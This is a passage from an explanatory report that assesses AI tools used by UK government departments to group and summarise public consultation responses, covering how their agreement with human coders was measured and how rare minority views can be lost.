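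For *Pathways to Work*, officials began generating themes before the consultation closed, as teams often do when they work by hand, so late responses did not influence the first list. After the deadline, the Incubator for AI checked another 200 responses per question to see whether the themes still fitted.

### Other ways to condense responses

Older tools group similar texts before anyone names the groups. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and an algorithm then groups the similar lists. The Department for Transport tested three methods of this kind, along with an older one that groups texts by the words they contain. In each case, a language model first split the responses into individual points.

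The table compares the resulting themes with those that people had identified. Recall is the share of the human themes that the method found, and precision is the share of the method's themes that matched a human one.

| Method | How it forms groups | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Assigns every point to the nearest of a set number of groups | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Hierarchical clustering | Joins the closest points, then the closest groups, up to a cut-off | 0.58 | 0.89 |
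| HDBSCAN | Looks for dense clusters above a minimum size | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| LDA | Looks for words that tend to occur together | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The department chose to use language models throughout, saying that this gave similar or better results and more consistent recall, but it didn't publish a figure for that approach in the same test. In its later evaluation, CAT's recall was 0.75, lower than the figure for K-means. The two tests may have used different responses, so the published numbers don't show which method is more accurate. The department's other reasons are more persuasive: it can add features to CAT more easily, and CAT should improve as language models do.

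Each method loses different information. K-means has to put the wheelchair user's comment about a taxi in some group, even if the nearest is about parking for shoppers. HDBSCAN can leave out any point outside a dense cluster, and a point made by only one person is rarely in one. LDA may separate "lost trade" from "fewer customers" because the words differ.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology tried BERTopic, another clustering tool, before building Consult. Users found its topics hard to understand and couldn't easily supply their own themes or assign more than one theme to a response.

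Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes a broader comparison by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. They analysed the same 63 United Nations documents about AI in four ways:

| Approach | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Five experts reading the documents | The most depth, including unstated assumptions and connections |
| A statistical topic model | 14 rough topics, with no quotations to support them |
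| A custom version of ChatGPT, with researchers guiding and checking it | 713 detailed labels with quotations, which the researchers developed into 12 themes |
| A script that sent each document to a GPT model automatically | 473 detailed labels with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine |

All four approaches covered the same main subjects, such as human rights and security. Turobov and Coyle thought the guided version of ChatGPT offered the best balance of depth and coverage, though it sometimes ignored instructions or produced spurious output. Even the script, which looks the most automatic, needed people to write the rules for reducing 57 themes to nine and to check the result against the quotations. Whoever writes those rules largely decides which themes appear. ThemeFinder's target of 30 is one such rule, and few officials using Consult are likely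 to know about it.

The study shows that the choice of method can considerably change the number of themes found in the same documents. Those documents were long, formal policy papers, so the study doesn't show which approach works best on thousands of short comments.

An official could skip the themes and ask a chatbot for one prose summary of all the responses. The summary takes minutes to produce and can explain how arguments relate, but it leaves no grid to check.

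If the responses don't fit into one request, the official can have the model summarise them in batches and then summarise the summaries. Each round uses only the previous round's text, so if a batch summary omits the minibus, later rounds can't restore it. "Some residents" in a batch summary could mean two people or 20, so the final summary can't weigh the batches properly. CAT and ThemeFinder also lose points when they merge lists, but they go back to the original responses for the mapping.

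Polis, an open-source consultation platform, avoids much of the summarising by asking people to vote. Participants submit short statements, and others agree, disagree or pass. The software then groups participants by how they voted and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support across them. On Mill Street, it might show that shopkeepers and supporters of cleaner air both want a taxi bay by the pharmacy, which a count of themes would miss.

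However, a vote doesn't record the reasons behind it, and a short statement has little room for evidence such as a traffic count. Polis also needs people to vote on each other's statements, so a council that already has written responses would have to ask the respondents to come back and vote.

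## How closely do the tools agree with human coders?

Researchers have tested Consult and CAT mainly by comparing each tool's labels with labels people gave the same responses. Published agreement scores range from 0.42 to 0.93 out of 1. Some of that variation comes from differences between consultations, but much of it comes from the design of the tests, especially whether people saw the tool's labels before choosing their own.

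### How the scores work

Recall and precision apply to labels as well as to lists of themes, with the human coder's choices counting as correct. In an example from the Incubator for AI, the reviewer marks a response with themes A and C, and Consult marks it only with A. Consult found one of the two themes, so its recall is 0.5. It added no wrong themes, so its precision is 1. Response 6 in the Mill Street consultation would get the same scores if the tool marked "lost trade" and missed the dialysis minibus.

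The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is 2 divided by the sum of 1/recall and 1/precision. In the example, that is 2 divided by (2 + 1), or 0.67, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.75. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, so a tool needs both high recall and high precision to score well. If a tool assigned all five Mill Street themes to response 6, its recall would be 1, but its precision would be 0.4 and its F1 score 0.57.

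Both development teams calculate an F1 score for each response and then average the scores, so a long answer with eight themes counts no more than a short answer with one. When neither the tool nor the reviewer assigns a theme to a response, the Incubator drops it from the average, while the Department for Transport scores it as a perfect 1, which raises its results by at most a percentage point.

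Another approach is to calculate the share of all cells in the grid of responses and themes, whether marked or empty, that two coders treated the same way. This overstates agreement because most cells are empty. The Mill Street grid has 50 cells, and a careful coder would mark ten of them. Someone who marked nothing would match that coder on the other 40, an agreement rate of 80 per cent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each coder marks a cell, and divides the result by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For the coder who marked nothing, the observed and chance figures are both 80 per cent, so kappa is 0. Suppose a second coder reads all the responses but files response 2 under safer walking and overlooks the minibus. The two coders agree on 47 cells out of 50, or 94 per cent. Chance would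 give about 69 per cent, so kappa is about 0.8.

Neither kappa nor F1 has a fixed pass mark. The Department for Transport cites two scales for kappa, and a score of 0.71 is "substantial" agreement on one and "moderate" on the other. The Incubator for AI described an F1 score of 0.76 as generally considered good, citing three web pages with different thresholds, one of which starts at 0.8. The UK government then announced that the score was "widely considered 'good'".

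### Consult's results

The score of 0.76 comes from the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Consult labelled the responses, and six reviewers split the checking between them. Each reviewer saw a response beside the list of themes, with Consult's choices already ticked, and could tick or untick any theme. The Incubator treated the reviewer's final choices as correct. Reviewers left the labels on 60 per cent of responses unchanged.

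Only one person checked each response, so the test couldn't measure how much two people would have disagreed. For that, the Incubator used an earlier, unpublished test on another consultation, in which two reviewers scored 0.81 for agreement with each other and chose identical themes for 62 per cent of responses.

The Incubator also compared how Consult and the reviewers ranked the themes, because it thinks policy depends more on which concerns are most common than on exact counts. Most themes moved by about one place or less, but on four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places. On the question the Incubator used as an example, Consult put theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277. After the reviewers' changes, B had 329 and A had 250, so an official relying on the tool's counts would have reported a different top concern.

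More than half of the labels that reviewers removed on that question were for theme A. The Incubator saw some good in this, because a team that finds a misunderstood theme early can reword its description and rerun the labelling. Without checks, the team would carry the same mistake through every response.

For the water call for evidence, the UK government reported that Consult had F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other. The government didn't say in its announcement whether the reviewers started from Consult's labels. The Independent Water Commission reported a high level of alignment but gave no figure.

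The government also announced that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. This isn't a fair comparison, because Consult had two chances to match and the groups had one. If agreeing means choosing identical themes, Consult matched both groups or neither on the 55 per cent of responses where they matched each other, and could match at most one on the rest. To reach 83 per cent, it must have matched both groups on between 38 and 55 per cent of responses, which puts its average match with a single group between about 60 and 69 per cent. That is still better than 55 per cent, but by much less than the gap of about 28 points between the published figures.

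The *Pathways to Work* trial, the largest test, had two phases. In the first, two people checked each answer, and they scored 0.710 against each other. In the second, one person checked each of 70,738 answers. Reviewers left 73 per cent unchanged, and Consult scored 0.816 against the reviewers. In the extra check after the consultation closed, Consult scored 0.849.

The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process, because it matched reviewers better than they matched each other. But reviewers in both phases started from Consult's labels, which makes this result likely even if the labels are poor. Suppose two people check the same 100 responses, and each changes the tool's labels on 20 of them without knowing what the other has done. The tool matches each person on 80 responses. Both people leave about 64 responses alone and both change about four, so they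 match each other on about 68 even if they make the same change to those four. The tool would match each person better than they match each other even if every change had corrected a real mistake.

The two scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave more feedback on the lists of themes between the phases. A clearer list would probably have helped the reviewers agree with each other too, but nobody measured agreement between reviewers in the second phase.

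In the second phase, reviewers added 19,047 labels to those Consult had assigned and removed 6,498, and they added more than they removed on every kind of question. Overall, Consult assigned about one label too few for every six answers, so its counts would tend to be too low.

The least favourable result comes from the November 2024 test in which DSIT also counted two policy advisers' procedural errors. A senior adviser gave what they thought was the correct answer for each response. From DSIT's description, all three advisers seem to have worked from the responses and not from Consult's labels. Consult matched the senior adviser on 62 per cent of themes, compared with 70 to 73 per cent for the two policy advisers, who matched each other 62 per cent of the time. Consult did about as well as people at the simpler tasks of judging whether a response answered the question and whether it supported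 the proposal.

### CAT's results

The Department for Transport tested CAT in two ways. In a blind evaluation, people coded the responses without seeing the tool's output. During live consultations, officials started from CAT's output and changed whatever they disagreed with.

The blind evaluation covered 11 questions and about 9,100 responses. Only three questions, with 200 responses each, came from a real government exercise, the call for ideas on a national transport strategy. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute collected the rest by recruiting people online to answer survey questions, and three other online workers then coded each answer. The answers averaged 30 to 40 words. More than nine-tenths of the blind evidence for CAT therefore comes from people answering a survey, not trying to influence a policy.

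The department tested theme generation by comparing CAT's themes with those human coders had listed. CAT found 124 of the 165 human themes, a recall of 75 per cent, with a range of 57 to 85 per cent across questions. Precision was 50 per cent, so half of CAT's themes matched nothing on the human list. The department says some of these could be real points that the human coders missed or thought too minor to list, while others could be the model's inventions. It didn't count how many were of each kind.

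Another language model compared every possible pair of themes and counted two themes as a match if they expressed the same point, even in different words. The department tested this model on pairs that people had already labelled, and it scored about 0.8. Some of the matches and misses are therefore probably the matching model's errors.

For theme mapping, the department gave CAT the human list of themes and asked it to label the responses. CAT's average F1 score was 0.75 and its kappa was 0.71. Recall was 0.90 and precision was 0.71, so CAT found most of the labels people had given and added many others. These figures imply that it used roughly a quarter more labels than the human coders. Consult's reviewers found the opposite problem, so officials can't assume that a tool will always overcount or always undercount.

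The live results were much better. Officials reviewed CAT's themes on 32 questions while reading a sample of the responses, and the department then compared the original and edited lists. Recall was 90 per cent and precision 91 per cent. Social researchers also checked the labels on 720 answers to seven questions, and CAT's F1 score was 0.93.

| Test of theme mapping | Did people see the tool's labels first? | Tool against people (F1) | People against each other |
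|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scotland | Yes | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Consult, water | Not stated in the announcement | 0.79 and 0.82 | F1 of 0.74 |
| Consult, *Pathways to Work* | Yes | 0.816 | F1 of 0.710, in an earlier phase |
| CAT, blind | No | 0.75 | Kappa of 0.34 to 0.77, depending on the question |
| CAT, live | Yes | 0.93 | Kappa of 0.75, on one question only |

### Why scores rise when people start from the tool's output

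In a live test, the tool's labels are compared with a reviewer's edited version of them. Any label the reviewer leaves unchanged counts as correct, even if the reviewer barely looked at it or noticed a mistake but didn't think it worth changing. The Department for Transport acknowledges that its live results carry a risk of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen.

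The difference is clearest in precision. In the blind mapping test, human coders hadn't chosen 29 per cent of the labels that CAT assigned. In the live test, reviewers rejected only about 4 per cent. They may have been too willing to accept doubtful labels, but CAT's labels may also have helped them notice second themes, since a person coding from scratch can easily miss a passing remark at the end of an answer.

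The department tested the themes from its transport strategy call for ideas both ways. On the three questions with a blind test, CAT's average recall was 0.75 and its average precision was 0.60. Across all 19 questions in the live exercise, recall was 0.84 and precision was 0.89. The comparison isn't exact, because the live exercise covered more questions and matched themes differently, but the respondents came from the same call for ideas. Precision rose far more than recall, as one would expect if officials usually keep a plausible theme when they read it, but people writing their own list would often have left it out.

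People agree more when they review existing labels than when they code separately, even when no AI is involved. On one of the transport strategy questions, two researchers separately coded the same 50 responses, with a kappa of 0.77. On the other two questions, each researcher coded alone and then reviewed a tenth of the other's work. The department reports agreement of 0.99 for these but doesn't specify the measure. If it is the plain agreement rate, the comparable figure for separate coding is 0.97, so the gap is small. If it is kappa, reviewing a colleague's labels removed nearly all the disagreement seen in separate coding.

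Reviewers in the live design had the advantage of knowing the policy area, unlike the online workers who coded most of the blind data. The department excluded 11 per cent of one blind dataset because workers failed attention checks. It had upgraded the models by the time of the driving-test and ports exercises, and thinks this probably explains the higher theme scores in those exercises.

The blind figures may be somewhat too high, because the department tried out improvements on the same 11 questions while it was building CAT, and it acknowledges a risk that it indirectly tuned the tool to them. A department estimating how closely CAT would match an independent coder on a new consultation should start from 0.75 and allow for a somewhat lower figure. The 0.93 is a better guide to how many labels its own staff are likely to change.

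### The campaign responses to Pathways to Work

Consult's lowest published scores also come from *Pathways to Work*, on responses submitted through a campaign on another organisation's website. The campaign asked its own questions, including what losing the Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, would mean for the respondent or someone they cared for. The Incubator for AI used Consult to label the answers to three of these questions and tested the results in the same two phases as for the main consultation.

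In the first phase, two people checked each of 1,000 answers per question. Consult's F1 scores against them were about 0.46 and 0.42, and the reviewers' score against each other was about 0.48. In the second phase, one person checked each of 500 answers per question, and Consult's F1 score was 0.86.

According to the Incubator's account, reviewers in both phases judged labels that Consult had already given, and the campaign test followed the same structure as the main one. If so, the reviewers in the first phase weren't working blind, and they changed many of the labels they saw, so anchoring can't have been very strong in that phase.

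The Incubator doesn't explain the jump. Someone may have improved the list of themes between the phases, as happened in the main consultation. The poor agreement between the reviewers supports this, because people may disagree when themes are vague or overlap. Better instructions for the reviewers could have had a similar effect. The people in the second phase may also have been less thorough or more inclined to accept what was on the screen. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

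The Incubator took the two phases together to suggest that Consult matches, and may surpass, the usual agreement between people. This conclusion compares Consult's score of 0.86 in the second phase with the reviewers' agreement of 0.48 in the first. If a better list raised Consult's score, it should also have raised the reviewers' agreement with each other, perhaps by as much. The Incubator could have settled the question by having two people check the same answers in the second phase.

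The same tool scored 0.42 in the first phase and 0.86 later, on answers to the same three questions. A good score on one consultation therefore gives a department only weak evidence of how the tool will perform on the next, or even on a later batch of the same one.

### When the tool writes the list and applies it

Most of these tests examine one step at a time. In CAT's blind mapping test, the tool worked from a list of themes that people had written, so its score didn't reflect whether it could find the themes itself. In a real consultation, the tool also drafts the list, so errors in the list carry over into the mapping.

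In *MIMDE*, Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues (2024) had language models draw up themes and then apply them, according to the Department for Transport. They compared the final labels with those of people who had used their own themes. The best F1 score was 0.45. When they tested 20 models on finding themes alone, recall ranged from 0.46 to 0.80.

CAT's blind results may explain why the combined score was so low. If a tool finds 75 per cent of the human themes, and 90 per cent of the responses that mention each one, it captures about 68 per cent of the human labels. If only half of its themes match a human theme, and 71 per cent of its labels under those themes are right, its precision is about 36 per cent. The resulting F1 score is about 0.47. This estimate is crude because it assumes that the missing themes are as common as the ones the tool found. Missing themes are often rarer, so the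 tool would miss fewer labels.

The low score also overstates the harm. When a tool's themes are narrower than the human ones, as CAT's sometimes were, a strict comparison may count its labels as wrong even though an official would find them more useful. Officials' edits to the list should prevent some errors too. For a department that planned to skip the editing, 0.45 would be more relevant than 0.93.

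The rule for deciding that two themes match can change the result considerably. In *The use of large language models for qualitative research*, Player, Hughes and colleagues (2025) tested a tool named DECOTA on four sets of survey answers. According to the department, two researchers compared DECOTA's themes with human ones and sorted them into those that agreed, complemented each other, conflicted or had no counterpart. DECOTA found 80 to 100 per cent of the human themes, depending on the question. That is better than CAT's 75 per cent, but the researchers counted a human theme as found even if DECOTA's theme only complemented it. Under that rule, if DECOTA produced the theme "parking for shoppers", it might be counted as having found the human theme "lost trade".

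A tool can also look better than it is when it is tested on responses written by a model. Francis and colleagues found that models did much better on artificial responses than on real ones. DSIT tested Consult's theme generation on artificial responses from invented people with known views. It concluded that the themes were representative and that spelling and grammar mistakes caused no difficulty. Real respondents probably change the subject, use irony or put their main point after a campaign slogan more often than invented ones do.

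### Who ran the tests, and on which models

All these scores for Consult and CAT come from the teams that built the tools. Francis and Esnaashari also worked on CAT. To their credit, the teams published weak results, such as the campaign scores and the half of CAT's themes with no human match, but they also chose the study designs and the headline comparisons. Because the Incubator has published Consult's code, an outside group could run it on an old consultation that people had coded without AI and report the result.

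A trial by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial services, had a different result, though it tested summaries instead of labels. In early 2024, staff and a language model summarised the same submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who didn't know that a model had written some of the summaries gave the staff's work 81 per cent of the available marks and the model's 47 per cent.

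The trial used Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. A current model would very probably do much better on the same task, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. The trial's design is still useful because the assessors judged both sets of summaries without knowing where they came from.

The British results are ageing too. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4o, which Consult was using in 2025, and DSIT was still quoting the Scottish score of 0.76 to civil servants in 2026. A newer model will probably score higher, but a department can't assume so. The Department for Transport found that small changes to CAT's instructions affected the results, and it had to rewrite and retest the instructions whenever it changed models.

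### How much people disagree

A score of 0.75 is better than it looks, because human coders don't agree perfectly with each other either. In CAT's test data, kappa between human coders ranged from 0.34 on one survey question to 0.77 on a transport strategy question. *Decoding Complexity* (Kirsten and colleagues, 2024) found that kappa between people fell from 0.97 to 0.63 when the material was harder and the lists of themes were longer. GPT-4's score fell from 0.97 to 0.56.

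On the eight survey questions, CAT agreed with each human coder slightly more than the coders agreed with one another. These coders were online workers who hadn't discussed the themes as a research team would. On the one blind question where trained researchers had built the list of themes together, the researchers agreed with one another clearly more than CAT agreed with them, with a kappa of 0.77 against 0.60. On the tenth question, from the Kharkiv survey, kappa was 0.92 for CAT against people and 0.75 for people against people, but the reviewers there started from CAT's labels. Across all ten questions, kappa averaged 0.56 for CAT against people and 0.52 for people against people. The evidence is fairly good that CAT can match a casual coder. The evidence on how it compares with a well-trained team is much thinner, because it comes from 50 responses to one question.

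A tool can also agree with each coder more than the coders agree with each other, for a good reason. If three coders each make a few odd choices, a tool that always picks the most usual reading will disagree with each coder only on that coder's odd choices, while any two coders will disagree on both sets. For counting common themes, the most usual reading is often what an official wants. It is less helpful with response 6 or 7 in the Mill Street consultation, where one coder may notice something the others overlooked.

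High agreement with people shows that the tool reads most responses roughly as ordinary readers do. For a large consultation with simple answers, that may be enough to support a statement such as "lost trade was one of the most common concerns". It doesn't show that the readings are correct. Two coders and the tool would agree perfectly if they all mistook the sarcastic response 9 for support for the council.

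Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, found that ChatGPT gave the same answer on repeated runs about 97 per cent of the time, on a setting that reduces randomness. Two trained people gave the same answer 79 per cent of the time, and two online workers 56 per cent. Consistency makes a count easier to reproduce but doesn't make it accurate, because a model that applies a theme wrongly will repeat the error nearly every time.

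Average scores hide this difference between human and machine mistakes. In a team of ten coders, one may apply a theme too generously and another too strictly, so their errors partly cancel out in the total. A tool applies the same reading to every response, so its errors are less likely to cancel out. In the Scottish consultation, reviewers removed theme A from 84 of the 318 responses where Consult had put it, more than one in four, but removed another theme on the same question from only two of 109. The overall score of 0.76 does not show which theme is less reliable. To find out, a department needs people to check enough responses under each theme.

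## What happens to views that few people express?

Average scores mostly reflect how well a tool handles points that many people make. A minority view is a point that only a small share of respondents make, whether or not they belong to a social minority. In the Mill Street consultation, the wheelchair user's comment about the taxi stop and the comment about the traffic count on Orchard Road were both minority views.

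### How a point gets lost

A minority view may never become a theme. If the model misses the dialysis minibus when it generates themes, and the official who edits the list doesn't read response 6, which mentions it, the report can't include the minibus and nothing in the results will show that it is missing.

*In your own words* (2026) used a neural network, limited to 32 themes, to find themes in people's descriptions of their own identity. The researchers then read 100 responses on each aspect of identity, such as race or gender, and noted recurring points that the network had missed. Most of these came up in 1 to 10 per cent of responses. For example, 9 per cent of the descriptions of gender also mentioned sexual orientation, which would be 450 people in a consultation with 5,000 responses. ThemeFinder works differently, but its target of 30 themes is a similar limit.

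Other points do become themes but lose their detail when themes are merged. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes the result of Consult's merging step as a "much smaller master list". If the taxi stop ends up inside a theme about parking, an official can recover it only by reading the responses behind that theme. People cause this loss too. Officials who edited CAT's lists deleted some themes as too specific.

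A point can also be left out of the report even when it has its own theme. The published tables for *Pathways to Work* list only the ten most common themes for a question. This loss is the easiest to reverse because the theme and its count are still on the dashboard, which only officials can see.

### A study of summaries and minority opinions

A prose summary can lose a point in any of these ways, and it has no grid in which to check for the omission. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the most detailed test of how such summaries treat unusual opinions. Its researchers asked ten questions on subjects such as tariffs, tipping, refugees and health insurance. A different group of 300 Americans answered each question in their own words, giving 3,000 opinions.

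Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions, and six new people rated each one. Each rater first wrote their own opinion on the question, then scored the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers used most of these ratings to train a small language model to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. On ratings it had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with the human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best general-purpose model they tried for this task had a correlation of about 0.20.

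Eighteen models then summarised sets of 10 to 300 opinions, and the judge scored each summary against every opinion in the set. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. They rose as the sets grew to about 100 opinions and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models make poor use of larger inputs. Alternatively, the first hundred opinions may contain nearly all the common points, and later ones may mostly add repeats and rare points that a short summary has little room for.

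To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new responses to each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways. They asked respondents whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and they used software to pick out the 10 per cent of responses least like their neighbours within each stance or topic. The software's selection included a response from someone who used AI to help brew kombucha.

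The two definitions picked out very different people, with less than 10 per cent overlap. People who felt they were in a minority often said fairly ordinary things, while those with unusual opinions often didn't realise they were unusual. Under both definitions, the summaries represented the minority less well:

| Group | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought most Americans would disagree | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
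| People whose responses were unlike the others | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| People chosen at random, as a control | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

Across all ten original questions, the average gap for unusual responses was 0.036, which the researchers describe as 34 times the gap for a random group. The ratio is large because a random group should have almost no gap, so it shows that the effect is real but is a poor guide to its size. The judge's scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to eight points on the raters' scale, so 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point on a rating from 1 to 5. The largest gap, 0.08, is about 0.6 of a point.

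An average drop of 0.3 could mean that the summaries reflected every unusual opinion slightly less well. It could also mean that they reflected nine out of ten unusual opinions as well as common ones and left out the tenth, so the person who held it gave a rating of 1 instead of 4. An official would worry much more about the second case, but the published averages would be the same in both.

The study has other limits. The judge was weakest on representativeness, the measure on which all these gaps are based. Some gap is almost inevitable for responses chosen because they are unlike the others, since any short summary will resemble them less. The study also included no summaries written by people, so it doesn't show whether an official would have done better.

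The gap was similar for all 18 models, from 0.031 to 0.040, even though they ranged from a tiny open model to GPT-5. This suggests that capability alone doesn't remove the problem, though more capable models have come out since.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the order of the responses affects the summary, but the study's revised version doesn't support this. Although its introduction still mentions order bias, the researchers found no consistent effect of position when they tested two models on 500 and 1,000 comments.

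### Attempts to make summaries fairer

One remedy is to instruct the model to reason with counts. People reason better about "8 people in 100" than about abstract proportions, and *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tested whether instructions based on this idea also help language models. The resulting opinion summaries were fairer, especially with larger models and stronger instructions to reason. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) notes that this kind of method gives less consistent results with smaller models, possibly because they have difficulty extracting the counts. CAT and Consult avoid that difficulty by using ordinary code to do the counting.

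If a model counts how many respondents share each view, it can give a view shared by 20 per cent about a fifth of the summary. Counting helps much less with a view shared by 0.5 per cent, because its proportionate share of a 400-word summary is two words. One of the fairness tests in *WARP* (2026), a system for answering questions about a community's opinions, instead favours the answer that covers more distinct viewpoints, even if rare ones get more than their share of the space.

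An official who wants a rough count of opinions needs a summary that gives each view space in proportion to how many people expressed it, while one who wants reasons needs a summary that covers a wider range of views. Beth Simone Noveck, who trains public servants in public engagement, argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that condensing responses is never neutral, because it determines what officials see. A department could at least decide which kind of summary it wants before asking for one.

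Summaries can also give rare views too much weight. *LLM-TA* (2025) used a language model to draw themes from interviews with parents of children born with a heart condition. A clinical expert found that some themes overemphasised rare, dramatic experiences. One theme, which drew heavily on cases of cardiac arrest, described relief at getting a diagnosis after a health crisis, but most parents whose child's condition was found by chance felt more anxious. Another exaggerated money worries that few parents had raised. Showing how many people raised each point would make such distortion easier to notice.

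Officials could also publish some of the original responses. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares algorithms for choosing among participants' own opinions, using questions about protest that mostly drew about 300 people each. A published response can't become blander in the way a theme can, but only a limited number can be published. If a council printed ten responses and divided the places in proportion to support, a view would need the support of about a tenth of respondents to be sure of a place.

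### Why the usual tests miss the problem

The average F1 score barely changes when a tool misses a rare theme. Suppose 25 of 5,000 responses raise a point that has its own theme, and the tool misses it every time. If the tool correctly finds the one other theme in each of those responses, their scores fall from 1 to 0.67, but the average across all responses falls by less than 0.002. If the point never became a theme, reviewers can't record it, and the score doesn't fall at all.

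The Incubator for AI also checked whether reviewers' changes altered the ranking of themes in *Pathways to Work*, and found that themes moved by half a place on average. It left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses to a question, because a small change in the count can move a rare theme many places. That makes sense for a ranking test, but the last question in the full consultation drew roughly 5,700 answers, so a theme raised by 280 people could have been left out.

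As the Incubator argues, uncommon themes matter less if officials mainly want to know which concerns are most common. But if they are looking for a problem they hadn't thought of, it may well be among the themes the check left out.

To check whether the list of themes was complete, the Incubator let reviewers mark a response "None of the above" if no theme covered its point. They did so for 4.5 per cent of responses in the trial's second phase, or about 3,200. The Incubator reasonably took this as reassurance that no common theme was missing. But the percentage doesn't show whether those responses contain one point that hundreds of people made or hundreds of points that a few people made each.

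The "None of the above" option may also miss points in responses that make more than one. Response 6 on Mill Street fits "lost trade", so a reviewer has little reason to choose "None of the above", even if the list has no theme for the minibus. This is especially likely with campaign responses that end with a personal sentence.

CAT's blind evaluation has a different weakness. For one transport strategy question, the researchers started the reference list of themes from 50 responses and added new points as they met them. Any rare point they missed but CAT found counted against CAT.

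### How many responses would an official have to read?

For a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, the Department for Transport's review calculator suggests a starting sample of 120, assuming no main theme falls below 5 per cent.

If a share *p* of respondents make a point, the chance that it appears at least once in a random sample of *n* responses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 5 per cent of respondents raise a theme, the chance that a sample of 120 misses it is 0.95^120, or about 0.2 per cent. If exactly 5 per cent raised each of the 15 themes, the chance that all of them appeared would be about 97 per cent, close to the calculator's target of 95 per cent.

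The chance falls quickly for rarer points:

| Share of respondents | People out of 5,000 | Chance of appearing in a sample of 120 | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 99.8% | about 60 |
| 2% | 100 | 91% | about 150 |
| 1% | 50 | 70% | about 300 |
| 0.5% | 25 | 45% | about 600 |

A point that 25 people make is slightly more likely to be missing from the sample than to appear in it. At the pace CAT users reported, a sample of 120 takes an official just over three hours and a sample of 600 takes 16 hours, and the official has to repeat this for every question.

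Even if the point appears in the sample, the official has to recognise that it matters. Someone who reads one response about a dialysis minibus can't tell from the sample that 24 other people mentioned it. Searching all the responses for "dialysis" or "hospital" would take a minute and might find the others.

The sample is a second check, because the model has already processed all 5,000 responses. Suppose the model missed 25 per cent of the points raised in 0.5 per cent of responses, the same share it missed of the themes people identified in the blind evaluation. If the sample independently missed 55 per cent of those points, both would miss about 14 per cent. The model probably does worse on rare points than on the average theme. If it missed 60 per cent of them, both would miss about a third.

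### CAT's search for rare themes

CAT also looks for rare points directly and lists them as "golden insights". In the live consultations, officials ended up with 749 of them, compared with 480 main themes. The driving-test consultation averaged 64 per question, about 380 in total.

CAT's golden insights are a real advantage over a list of common themes alone, and hardly any department would pay people to read 25,600 answers in search of rare points. The live results also look good. Officials kept most of the golden insights that CAT proposed (92 per cent precision) and added few of their own (90 per cent recall).

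The recall figure reflects only the omissions that officials noticed, so it is less reassuring than it looks. In the driving-test consultation, recall was 100 per cent, meaning that officials added no rare themes. But suppose they read 120 of the 25,600 answers to a question. They would have had only an 11 per cent chance of seeing a point that 25 people made, so they would probably not have noticed if the model had left it out.

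The ports consultation gives better evidence because officials read every answer, and they still added no rare themes. However, each question drew only about 34 answers, so the model had much less text in which to overlook something. On the transport strategy, with about 2,300 answers per question, recall for golden insights was 84 per cent.

No blind evaluation has tested the golden insights separately, because the department's blind data doesn't distinguish rare themes from main ones. In the driving-test consultation, the researcher who checked the labels looked only at the main themes. It is therefore unclear whether CAT links a rare theme to everyone who raised it, and a theme with a count of three might have been raised by 30 people.

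Officials also see only the rare points that the model has classified as relevant. Some users asked for clearer guidance on how golden insights differ from main themes, which suggests that the distinction isn't obvious to people either. Someone still has to decide which of several hundred rare themes go into the report.

CAT has another optional feature that may suit some consultations better. It flags responses that depart from the usual pattern, and officials can set it to look for concrete proposals, personal experiences, technical expertise or the perspectives of disabled people. On Mill Street, it could pick out the responses about the traffic count and the wheelchair user's taxi without anyone having to decide whether either was a theme. The department hasn't reported how accurate the feature is.

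### Human analysts lose rare points too

Traditional analysis can also miss rare views when it relies on samples, and it often has no second check. If researchers draw up their themes from 100 to 200 responses, a point that 0.5 per cent of respondents make has a 39 to 63 per cent chance of appearing in the sample. In a sample of 50, the chance is 22 per cent. Even on the pessimistic assumption that CAT overlooks 60 per cent of such points, CAT and a sample of 120 responses together would catch about two-thirds of them.

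Manual coders can catch some of the views that few people express if they read every response and add to their list of codes when they find something new. But a team that codes only a sample won't read most of the responses.

The case for the tools is therefore fairly good when the alternative is a hurried team working from a sample, but weaker when a careful team could read a few hundred responses in full. The published evaluations of CAT and Consult don't compare people with the tools specifically on rare points, so they don't settle the question.

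### Do the tools treat social groups equally?

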